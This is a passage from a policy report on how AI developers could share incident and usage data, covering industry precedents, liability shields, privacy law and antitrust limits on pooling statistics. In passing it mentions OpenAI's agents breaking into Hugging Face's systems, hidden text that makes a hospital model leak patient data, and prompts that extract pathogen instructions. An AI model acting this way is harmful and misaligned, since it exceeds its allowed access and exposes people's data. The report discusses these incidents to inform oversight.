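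INPO is also a better precedent than FINRA for collecting figures on ordinary operation. The nuclear industry tracks the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year. If two reactors each have two such shutdowns, but one ran for 7,000 hours and the other for 3,500, their rates are 2 and 4. Operators agreed to count these shutdowns against operating hours, and they report both figures. AI developers have not agreed on an equivalent rate, such as wrong summaries per million produced.

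The safety record of American reactors improved greatly after 1979, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the Commission tightened its own rules in the same years.

### What would keep an AI developer in

AI developers don't face FINRA's kind of pressure. Hassabis's second stage would create it, because a company that failed the tests couldn't deploy its model in the United States. But only the government can impose that condition, and the three companies are now planning without it.

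AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear operators' insurer. They don't need insurance to release a model, so no insurer can make joining the standards body a condition of release. Developers also don't share the cost of one another's accidents.

AI developers share some risk to their reputation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own. But the companies compete much more directly than nuclear operators did in 1979. Most of those operators were local monopolies, so a utility that learned of another's faulty valve couldn't use the information to take its customers. If OpenAI told Anthropic how often its models dropped medicines from letters, Anthropic's sales staff could use the figure to win customers from OpenAI.

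Fear of the government may be the most effective pressure on developers so far. After the government froze Anthropic's strongest models in June, OpenAI agreed to restrict its next model to vetted partners at launch in the hope of avoiding the same treatment, Axios reported. Developers have good reason to prefer a predictable test to the risk of a freeze. But this pressure applies to dangerous models, and no official has threatened to freeze a model because its developer withheld usage data, such as the number of hospitals using it.

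Hassabis also expects prestige to help, since being classed as a frontier developer would show that a company matters. Under his plan, however, a company earns that label by building a model that scores well enough on benchmarks, so it could qualify even if it refused to share any usage data.

Customers may have more influence over usage data. If large hospitals and banks bought only from vendors whose model suppliers reported to the Authority, a developer that left would lose money. The hospitals and banks would first need to know which model their vendor uses.

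### Five choices that decide what it could see

| | FINRA | INPO | Planned Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A board on which public members outnumber industry ones | A board of nuclear industry executives | Undecided; three developers are leading the planning |
| Who must join | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | No one by law, but insurance depends on it | Undecided |
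| What members owe | Documents on demand, complaint statistics, trading records | Access for reviewers, event reports, performance figures | Incident reports, under rules not yet written |
| Who sees the data | FINRA and the SEC; the public sees many disciplinary cases | Members, the insurer and, for some of it, the regulator | Not reported |
| What follows refusal | Fines, suspension, expulsion | A poor rating, pressure from other chief executives, dearer or lost insurance | Not set out |

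Who governs a standards body affects what it measures. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare developers that pay for their own evaluation with the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They also doubt that the public would trust a body that examines only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Figures on AI use by sector would help with those subjects. The founding developers would have little commercial reason to collect them, but public members of the board might have other reasons to do so.

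Some of the possible advisers could also have conflicts of interest. 李 reports that the working group's list of possible scientific advisers, some of whom had not been approached, includes Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the field well, but METR might need the Authority's approval as an auditor, and Christiano would help set standards for OpenAI.

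Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies commit funding and access to their models for several years in one agreement, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. The same agreement could cover usage data. Each member would send a monthly table of finished tasks by industry and model version, plus a log of outages. A member that stopped sending these after a bad month would also break its funding commitment.

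The Authority would have to keep those tables away from the founders' own staff. Secure aggregation gives a group of only three little protection, so it looks safer to have a separate body with no seconded employees compile the tables, and to include more companies than the founders in the public totals. The easiest penalty to impose for refusing to report would be a public list of the companies that had reported on time. This penalty is weak, but it requires no new law, and a hospital could check the list before signing a contract.

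### Rules that founders write for their rivals

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. Cohere competes with the founders, so Gomez has an interest here too. But even founders acting in good faith could choose tests, paperwork and audits that only companies like theirs can afford. If meeting the Authority's standards cost $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend 25 percent.

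The founders would also decide who may audit. An open-weight developer might find that approved auditors expect controls it can't have, such as the ability to switch off a model after release. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, argues that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but that developers must not set the standards alone and government must have the final say.

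Hassabis's answer is to require review only for models that reach a certain score on the Authority's benchmarks, which would exempt start-ups and universities whose models score lower. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but could be included later if their models became capable enough. The threshold answers much of the objection to testing, provided that someone other than the founders sets it.

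A threshold based on capability would be a mistake for monitoring use. Current models can write a discharge letter fairly easily, so the hospital's vendor may well choose a small, cheap one well below the frontier. Older models would also drop below the threshold as the Authority raised its benchmarks, even while thousands of businesses still relied on them. If exempt models wrote 70 percent of the country's discharge letters, the Authority could test every frontier model well and still have no data on most of the letters.

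A separate threshold based on use would fit better. Any company whose models complete more than, say, 10 million tasks a month for other organisations would have to provide the table of totals but would be exempt from the 30-day review. This would add little work for a medium-sized developer, which already counts requests to bill for them, though it would take some extra work to sort them by industry. Confidentiality would be harder to protect, because a start-up that sells only to hospitals would reveal its entire business in the health care row, which it would especially want to keep from the larger developers on the Authority's board.

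Open-weight developers couldn't fill in the table, so the companies that host their models for others, including cloud providers, would have to do it instead. This would also cover Chinese open-weight models running on American servers, even though the models' developers are unlikely to join an American industry body. A hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would still be missing from the count.

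## Liability, confidentiality and privacy

A company's lawyers can stop it from sharing records that its engineers would hand over. They usually worry most about lawsuits, but customer contracts and data protection law can also prevent sharing. US laws reduce the legal risk of sharing information about cyberattacks and medical errors, but they cover few of the figures a shared monitor would need.

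### How a report becomes evidence

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant that suggests doses for doctors to approve. After an update, the assistant sometimes reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms. A child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) should get 300 milligrams of a painkiller, at 15 milligrams per kilogram, but the assistant suggests 660. Pharmacists catch three such errors in February. The hospital reports them to a shared monitor on 1 March and keeps using the assistant.

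In June a pharmacist misses one, and a child suffers a serious overdose. In an American court, the case might go like this:

1. The parents sue for negligence. They have to show that the hospital didn't take reasonable care and that this caused the injury.
2. Their lawyers demand the relevant documents, a stage called discovery. Unless a legal privilege covers the March report, the hospital must hand it over. The lawyers can also subpoena the monitor's copy.
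3. The report proves that the hospital knew of the danger three months before the overdose.
4. The lawyers argue that a careful hospital would have switched the assistant off or warned its staff. In many states, a jury can add punitive damages if it thinks the hospital knowingly ignored the danger.
5. If the monitor sent the report to the vendor in March, the parents can use it against the vendor too, for failing to fix the program or warn other hospitals.

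A lawyer who foresees all this may tell the hospital to phone the vendor and write nothing down. That would be bad for patients and might not help the hospital much. The pharmacists' corrections are in the patients' charts anyway, and a hospital can be negligent for missing a danger it should have noticed. If the hospital reported the errors and switched off the assistant the same day, the report would help its defence. A report does the most damage to a hospital that describes a danger and then does nothing, which seems fair. But the lawyer has to advise the hospital before knowing whether it will respond well enough.

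Statistics can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose the monitor tells each hospital how its figures compare with the average. If pharmacists at one hospital correct 40 doses in 10,000 and the average is 5, a plaintiff will argue that the hospital should have investigated. The hospital may simply have more careful pharmacists, but it would have to persuade a jury of that.

### The warning nobody read

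The monitor emails its warning to a second hospital on 10 March, but the recipient no longer works there. In April the same error harms one of the hospital's patients, and the unopened email is evidence that the hospital was warned. A hospital that never joined the monitor would have no such email, so lawyers may advise against receiving warnings as well as sending them.

The risk grows with the number of warnings. If a monitor sends 500 warnings a year and 10 concern software that the hospital uses, staff have to find those 10, and the hospital ends up with a record of ignoring the other 490, even though it had good reason to. Sending warnings only to users of the affected model version would reduce both the staff's work and the hospital's legal risk.

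### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a safe harbour for sharing information about cyberattacks, a rule that shields companies from liability if they meet set conditions. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure in line with the Act. Other parts of the Code add further protections.

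| Subject | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving the information | People can still sue over the security failure itself |
| Antitrust law | Companies may exchange threat information and help one another | Only to prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat |
| Public-records requests | Governments must withhold what companies share with them | The company's own records stay open to courts |
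| Regulation | Agencies can't use the information against a company's lawful activities | It can inform new rules on preventing cyber threats |
| Privilege and trade secrets | Giving the information to the federal government waives neither | The clause doesn't cover giving it to another company |

Companies may share information only for a cybersecurity purpose, and they must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. To get the liability protection when sharing with the federal government, they generally have to use Homeland Security's channel. Inspectors general have not found violations of the privacy rules in their recent reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

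Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* describes CISA 2015's privilege protections (last row of the table) as a way to encourage exchanges between competitors, but the law's clause on waiver mentions only the federal government. A company that sends its lawyers' analysis of an attack to a competitor may therefore lose privilege over it.

The Act also doesn't generally prevent a warning from being used as evidence in court. A 2022 law on mandatory cyberattack reports does keep those reports out of evidence, and it bars lawsuits over submitting them, according to its text on GovInfo.

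As for the unread email, the 2015 Act states that it creates no duty to warn others or to act on a warning. This gives less protection than immunity, because a court could still find such a duty under ordinary negligence law.

### Lapses and renewals

The Act is in force in early December 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It first expired on 30 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2025). Congress revived it that November, until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another renewal on 3 February. This renewal applied retroactively to the first lapse (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap spending bill then moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

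In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would do so, but the Senate version wouldn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he first wants a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap to extend the Act (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

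Retroactive protection helps a company that has already been sued, but it couldn't help a lawyer decide in October 2025 whether a warning could go out. The effect on sharing still seems to have been modest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, which would matter for AI, where most exchanges are new. But the first lapse lasted only about six weeks, so his experience is weak evidence of what would happen if the Act lapsed permanently.

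### Which AI records the Act leaves out

All these protections depend on two definitions. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm from an incident. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. The second definition excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

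The table applies this wording to records from the earlier examples. Courts could read some of it differently.

| Record | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that makes a hospital's model leak patient details | Yes | It gets at data without permission |
| A prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen | Arguable | It defeats a safeguard, but may not harm the system or its data |
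| Accounts that copy a model through distillation | Arguable | The copying is unauthorised, but it may only break consumer terms |
| AI-written scripts for a phone fraud | Probably not | The target is a person's money, unless the callers also want passwords |
| A log of an outage after a faulty update | No | Nobody made an unauthorised effort |
| The report of dosing errors | No | The assistant made a mistake, and nobody attacked it |
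| A monthly count of discharge letters by model | No | It describes no threat |

Daniel told Roll Call he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover a lot of what AI needs, but he would add distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* concludes that the Act doesn't cover the current risks. Its writers gave input on a 2026 antitrust bill that would fill part of the gap. The two readings differ on the table's "arguable" rows, but neither would protect the last three records, which matter most for aggregate monitoring. A company that shares a count of its AI use has to rely on ordinary law and its contract with the monitor.

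### What the old advisory council protected

Companies also discuss risks with officials in person. Their main forum was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) until the Department of Homeland Security cancelled it in March 2025 (HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*). Accounts differ on what companies lost. Health-ISAC described the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, as lacking CIPAC's liability protection, while CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presented the way meetings avoid transparency laws as a key difference between the two.

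The notice that created CIPAC doesn't support either account very well. The Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006) exempts the council from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires advisory committees to meet in public, release their papers and give 15 days' notice before closing a meeting. The notice grants no immunity from lawsuits or antitrust law. The 2026 notice, which CyberScoop quotes, exempts ANCHOR-CI from the same Act.

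Members may have felt safer because they could speak privately. They may also have been thinking of a separate 2002 law that restricts how critical-infrastructure information that companies voluntarily submit to the government can be used in civil lawsuits. That law didn't end when CIPAC did.

ANCHOR-CI was set up on 1 July 2026 to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026). Its exemption doesn't fully protect participants from lawsuits, because a closed meeting doesn't stop a subpoena. If the hospital described its dosing errors to one of the councils, the parents' lawyers could still ask for the hospital's own notes of the meeting. It's also unclear how AI developers would join ANCHOR-CI. CIPAC drew its private members from councils that each sector organised for itself, whereas CISA appoints the members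 of ANCHOR-CI. CISA could give developers seats on one of the new cross-sector councils, which deal with emerging threats.

### Protected reports in medicine

The dosing report would be better protected under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. This law lets hospitals report errors to patient safety organisations, which are expert bodies that have certified to the US health department that they meet its conditions and are on its official list. A report that a hospital prepares for one of these organisations and sends to it is privileged. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain it or use it in court, and people generally can't get it through public-records requests. The organisation's analysis has the same protection. Exceptions are narrow. For example, a judge in a criminal case can release a report after reviewing it in private, if it contains evidence of a crime that isn't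 reasonably available elsewhere.

The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. The parents could still obtain their child's chart, the order for 660 milligrams and the assistant's ordinary logs. They could also question the pharmacist under oath, including about what he saw in February. But they couldn't get the March report if the hospital had prepared it for a patient safety organisation.

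Hospitals have disputed the limits of the privilege, especially when a state requires the same information. The supreme courts of Kentucky in 2014 and Florida in 2017 ruled that hospitals couldn't use the Act to withhold incident reports that state rules already required. If an AI law made the dosing report compulsory, the report could therefore lose its protection.

Evidence that the system makes patients safer is limited. In a 2019 survey by the health department's inspector general, more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those found it valuable, and most thought the feedback had helped prevent later errors. But hospitals were judging a service they had chosen to use. The inspector general also reviewed the records of hospitalised Medicare patients and found that 27 percent suffered some harm in October 2008, just before the first organisations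 began work, and 25 percent in October 2018. Harm might have increased without the Act, so these figures can't measure its effect, but they make a dramatic improvement unlikely.

The health department also pools anonymised reports from these organisations in a national network of databases. This is fairly close to a shared monitor for medicine, except that it doesn't measure exposure. The privilege covers only health care providers and the listed organisations. The Act would not protect a list of dosing errors that the vendor itself compiled across 50 hospitals, or a bank that reported a faulty loan assistant.

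### What the injured family loses

If the March report were privileged, the parents would lose their best proof that the hospital knew. The three earlier corrections are in other children's charts, which the parents' lawyers would have trouble finding without the report that lists them. A hospital could also send embarrassing documents to a safety organisation mainly to hide them.

The usual defence of the privilege is that the hospital wouldn't have written the report without it, so the parents lose nothing they would otherwise have had. This is convincing for a frank analysis that nobody required, but not for routine logs, which the hospital needs to treat patients and would keep anyway.

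A similar law for AI could protect the report and the analysis, but require operators to keep plain logs that courts can see. The dosing assistant's logs would record the model version, the weight it read, the dose it suggested and the dose the patient received. The parents could then use the logs instead of the report to prove what went wrong in their child's case. The monitor could also publish error rates by model version, to help the parents show that the danger was known.

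The privilege could also end after 30 days unless the hospital had documented what it did about the danger. The hospital that kept using the assistant until June would then lose the privilege, while one that added a weight check on 5 March would keep it, even if the check later failed. Courts would have to decide what counts as a response, and that uncertainty would make lawyers cautious again, so the condition should be simple. But an unconditional privilege would protect a hospital equally whether or not it fixed the problem, which is hard to justify to the injured child's family.

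### Secrets and customer contracts

Even where liability is not a concern, a developer may not be free to share the records. Some of the figures, such as its monthly volume in health care, are its own trade secrets. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that sends its volumes to a monitor without a confidentiality agreement could lose the protection. A good agreement largely prevents this. In a lawsuit, a judge can let only the lawyers and their experts see the figures, so trade secrecy needn't deprive an injured person of evidence.

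Customer contracts are a bigger obstacle. Businesses often buy AI services on the condition that the developer uses their data only to provide the service, obey the law and enforce its own rules against misuse. Some also require the developer to delete prompts immediately, which leaves nothing to analyse later. Under US health privacy law, a vendor that handles patient data for a hospital may use it only as its contract with the hospital allows, and it needs permission even to strip out the patients' identities for its own purposes. An AI developer working as the vendor's subcontractor can't have broader rights than the vendor.

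To count requests for discharge letters, the developer might therefore need permission in both the hospital's contract with the vendor and its own. Counting requests by model version is easier, since the developer has to do much of that for billing. This is one reason to expect pooled figures on volume before pooled figures on tasks. Even for cyber threats, the 2015 Act leaves contracts and trade secret rights in place, according to its text on GovInfo.

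A standard contract clause could let vendors and developers sort requests automatically and share totals that cover at least, say, 20 customers. Large hospital groups could ask for the pooled results in return. Many contracts run for several years, so the clause would take a while to cover most requests.

### Pooled records under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, so a truly anonymous total falls outside it. But a company that computes the total from prompts has to process personal data to do so, and it needs a legal basis for that processing. The rules are stricter for health data, which discharge letters contain.

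A vendor is usually the hospital's "processor", so it may handle the letters only on the hospital's instructions. If it decided on its own to analyse them for a monitor, it would become a "controller" for that use and have to justify it. The hospital can authorise the count more easily, because the GDPR treats statistics as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place.

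Individual records are harder to pool than totals. If the vendor numbers each letter to prevent double counting, the number is still personal data for the vendor, which can link it to a patient. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data does not necessarily count as personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. Most of the GDPR's duties might therefore not apply to the monitor, but the vendor and the hospital would keep theirs.

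Lists of banned accounts can't be anonymous, since their purpose is to recognise the same person at another company. Preventing fraud can be a legitimate reason to share them, but the companies have to weigh it against the interests of the people listed, and extra restrictions apply to data about criminal offences. People can generally ask to see their entry and have mistakes corrected. If a developer bans an innocent customer because of a match, it needs to know which company supplied the entry, and that company needs to have kept the evidence.

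## Competition law

Competition law, called antitrust in the US, limits what a company can share with its rivals. Figures on who uses which model are as useful to a sales department as to a safety team, and authorities have long suspected that companies that exchange such figures compete less. Companies can still lawfully pool statistics if they design the pool carefully, but US agencies have withdrawn their guidance on which designs were safe.

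### How shared figures can raise prices

Suppose three developers each process 100 million discharge letters a month. They charge $10 per thousand letters and have costs of $6, so each earns $400,000 a month. One of them quietly cuts its price to $9, attracts another 150 million letters and earns $750,000 a month. When the other two notice and match the price, each developer returns to 100 million letters and earns $300,000 a month.

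The price cut is profitable only if the rivals respond slowly. If they take six months, the developer earns $6.3 million over the year, compared with $4.8 million if it leaves its price unchanged. If all three see one another's volumes every month and the rivals respond after one month, it earns only $4.05 million. A developer that expects this won't cut its price. Hospitals then pay more, even though the developers have not agreed on prices.

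### Illegal in itself, or judged by its effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts usually apply one of two standards. Agreements to fix prices or divide up a market are illegal "per se", which means a court won't consider whether the companies had good reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

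The rule of reason applies to an exchange of information on its own. But an exchange can also serve as evidence of a hidden agreement on prices, which would be illegal per se. If hospitals sued over a pool of AI usage figures, a court applying the rule of reason would take roughly these steps:

1. The hospitals have to show that the exchange harmed competition, for example by keeping prices up.
2. The developers then have to show that it also helped competition, perhaps because buyers could compare how reliable the models were.
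3. The hospitals can reply that older or less detailed figures would have brought the same benefit with less harm.

The third step should shape a monitor's design. If quarterly totals by industry are enough to track reliance on AI, weekly figures by customer will be hard to defend.

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1920s still illustrate the difference. In 1921 the court ruled against hardwood producers who had reported each sale to their association, including the price and the buyer. The association circulated the details and warned members against producing too much. Four years later, the court allowed makers of maple flooring to share average costs and summaries of past sales. Their reports didn't name customers, and the statistics were also public.

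Private plaintiffs who win can generally recover three times their losses, and executives who fix prices can go to prison. So a lawyer may advise a company against joining a pool even if the pool would probably survive a lawsuit.

### Which records are risky

The risk depends on what a rival could do with a record. The table sorts the kinds of data a shared monitor might collect.

| Record | Risk | What a rival could do with it |
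|---|---|---|
| Attack indicators, such as the hidden text that hijacks a hospital's model | Low | Block the attack |
| Sector totals from many companies, several months old | Low, if nobody can work out one company's figure | See how fast the market is growing |
| Error rates by model version | Low if customers see them too; higher if only developers do | Improve its own model, or learn that it needn't bother |
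| Current usage by customer | High | Spot a price cut and see which customer left |
| Spare computing capacity | High | Raise prices when competitors can't take on more customers |
| Release dates and planned prices | Very high | Postpone its own release or price cut |

Error rates are an unusual case because developers may not want competitors' sales staff to quote them, but antitrust law encourages that kind of competition. If only the developers see the figures, and all three learn that their models leave out medicines equally often, none of them has much reason to spend money on fixing the problem.

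Secure aggregation doesn't change the legal analysis much, because the analysis depends on what competitors learn from the output. In a small pool, a company can subtract its own figures from the total to estimate its competitors' figures.

### The withdrawn safety zone

For about 30 years, US companies had a rule of thumb for sharing statistics. It came from policy statements that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued for health care providers in the 1990s, though lawyers in other industries also relied on them. The statements described a "safety zone" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages.

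Suppose three large developers pool their monthly usage totals.

| Condition of the safety zone | Pool of three developers |
|---|---|
| A third party, such as a trade association or government agency, runs the survey | Passes if an independent body compiles the figures |
| The data are more than three months old | Passes if the pool waits |
| At least five companies contribute to each published statistic | Fails |
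| No company accounts for more than 25 percent of the statistic | Fails, because the largest of three has at least a third |

The agencies also required enough aggregation that recipients couldn't identify any one company's prices or wages.

The three-month delay makes some sense. In the discharge-letter example, if rivals respond after three months, the price-cutter earns $4.95 million for the year, slightly more than the $4.8 million it would have earned without the cut. With different numbers, three months could be too short to make the cut profitable. Large AI contracts also often run for a year or more, so a three-month-old figure may still describe a customer's current supplier. The 91-day delay in the Senate's Workforce Transparency Act may well come from the same rule.

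Adding members doesn't easily bring the largest developer's share down to 25 percent. If the three developers handle 50, 30 and 20 million tasks, new members would have to bring another 100 million, as many as the first three combined, to raise the total to the 200 million needed. The 25 percent test also applies to each published figure, so a pool could meet it for the whole economy but fail it for health care. The monitor could then merge health care with another sector or publish a broad range.

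The 25 percent limit complicates measuring shared dependency. If one developer's model writes 70 percent of discharge letters, a fault in it could reach most hospitals, but the limit would keep the total for discharge letters outside the safety zone. A sensible answer is to give the detailed figure to a health regulator, which doesn't compete for the customers, and publish only a warning that concentration is high.

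A pool outside the safety zone was not automatically illegal, because a court would still apply the rule of reason. But the safety zone no longer exists. The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements in February 2023, saying they were too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC withdrew them in July. The four conditions are still a useful checklist for lawyers, but no agency now promises to accept a pool that meets them.

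### How a data service became a defendant

In September 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a third party that collected data from meat processors and sold them reports on their industry. The reports left out the processors' names. According to the complaint, the company's customers accounted for more than 90 percent of American sales of broiler chickens and turkeys and more than 80 percent of pork sales.

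The Justice Department alleged that Agri Stats's data were recent and so detailed that processors could often work out which plant or company a line described. The reports covered prices, costs and output. Processors had to supply their own data to get them, and the supermarkets and restaurants that bought the meat couldn't get them. Agri Stats also allegedly used the figures to show processors where they could charge more. The company denied breaking the law, and in May 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the case.

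So an organisation that doesn't sell the product can still face a lawsuit over the exchange it runs, and removing names may not protect it. An AI monitor could avoid most of what the government objected to in Agri Stats by publishing its main statistics for everyone, including the hospitals that buy AI, and by not advising on prices. It should also be careful with comparisons, because telling a developer that it charges less per letter than average gives it a reason to charge more, whereas telling a hospital that its pharmacists correct more doses than average concerns safety.

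The requirement to contribute before seeing the reports is harder to judge, because it isn't illegal in itself but becomes a problem when it keeps buyers out. Pools often use it to stop companies from taking data without giving any. A monitor could instead leave the statistics open and reward contributors with something harmless, such as early technical warnings.

### The European rules

The EU similarly distinguishes between agreements that restrict competition "by object", which need no proof of actual effects, and those that restrict it "by effect". Exchanging plans for future prices can be a restriction by object. In July 2024 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which Portuguese banks had shared planned loan margins and recent lending volumes. It ruled that an exchange of sensitive information can be a restriction by object even without a separate agreement on prices.

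An older case is closer to sharing usage statistics, because the companies exchanged no prices. Eight manufacturers with about 88 percent of British tractor sales pooled registration data, which let each see how many tractors its rivals had sold in small areas. The European Commission prohibited the exchange in 1992 on the grounds that, in a market with so few sellers, such detail removed the uncertainty that makes companies compete. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1998. A monthly table of AI tasks by developer, industry and region would look very similar to the tractor data.

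The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors set no fixed safe harbour for sharing statistics, so companies have to judge for themselves whether the data are old and aggregated enough, given how concentrated the market is and how quickly prices change. Fully aggregated figures are usually fine, though the Commission doesn't rule out problems in a market with only a few sellers. The law also presumes that a company takes account of sensitive information it receives from a competitor, unless the company clearly objects. A developer that receives a rival's customer figures should therefore object promptly, even if it never asked for them.

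Anonymity and indirect exchange don't exempt a pool from these rules either. A monitor serving both Europe and America would probably need to satisfy the stricter interpretation of each jurisdiction's rules by sharing few details, waiting a long time before sharing them, and giving sales staff no access.

### Guidance since 2014

American agencies have been much more permissive about companies sharing information on cyberattacks than on sales. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of a malicious program, without raising antitrust concerns. Congress added a statutory exemption for such sharing in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

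In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on working with competitors. These also had safety zones, based mainly on market share, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as a way to make enforcement more predictable. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying that the guidelines hadn't kept up with court decisions or with technologies such as AI, and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes. They told companies to consult the statutes and case law instead.

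But a footnote kept the 2014 statement in force and repeated that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". Developers can therefore still rely on official reassurance when sharing most attack indicators. Neither the old health care statements nor the general guidelines give them any reassurance about sharing usage statistics.

On 23 February 2026, the agencies, under new leadership, opened a consultation on replacing the guidelines. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC and had voted against the withdrawal, said that withdrawing the guidelines had left "millions of businesses in the dark", according to the Justice Department. The agencies asked which new technologies and business models needed guidance and gave "information and data sharing" as an example. Comments were due by 24 April.

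Several think tanks asked the agencies to address AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wanted guidance specifically on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center asked the agencies to presume that genuine joint research on AI helps competition if it stays within reasonable limits. The American Action Forum thought new guidance could address information exchanges, but warned against too much detail. Developers had wanted guidance for some time. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to say what safety coordination the law permits.

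The agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidelines. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still asking for them in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Officials' statements have been mixed. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said at the launch of the consultation that the law encourages collaborations that help competition. In April, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he said he wanted America to be a "giant" in AI, but without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". Both statements are reasonable, but a lawyer could not use either to decide whether three developers can pool last quarter's totals.

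### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led the effort in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or companies they control, stealing, copying or misusing AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
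- AI substantially helping someone to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- AI disrupting critical infrastructure in a way that is likely to have a significant effect on security or public health
- people losing much of their ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI improving itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
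- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The bill would let companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, and agree to delay or limit an AI system to reduce such a risk. The cooperation would have to be for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, though the bill's definition of that phrase allows an "insubstantial" part of the cooperation to serve other purposes.

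If sued, a company would have to prove that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for that purpose. A company that received information would have to use it only for security and keep internal controls to prevent other uses. The exemption for exchanging information wouldn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or sharing data on prices or costs.

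Before agreeing to delay or limit AI, the companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The bill's text doesn't require notice for sharing information, although the summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), says companies must give notice before "any coordinated action". The bill also sets no waiting period and doesn't require the department's approval, so companies could start the restriction the same day they give notice. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their case, or if their actions were likely to make AI security worse overall.

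If two developers tried to prevent distillation by agreeing to cut off a reseller of fraudulent accounts, their agreement might count as a boycott, which the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit. They might instead describe it as an agreement to limit the "use" of their AI and notify the Justice Department. The bill doesn't make clear which description a court would accept.

Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) says in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* that the bill's exemption would cover exchanges through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Google is the only frontier developer on the office's list of supporters, which also includes Health-ISAC. The bill is with the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and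 Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action since the bill was introduced.

### Whether the bill would cover usage statistics

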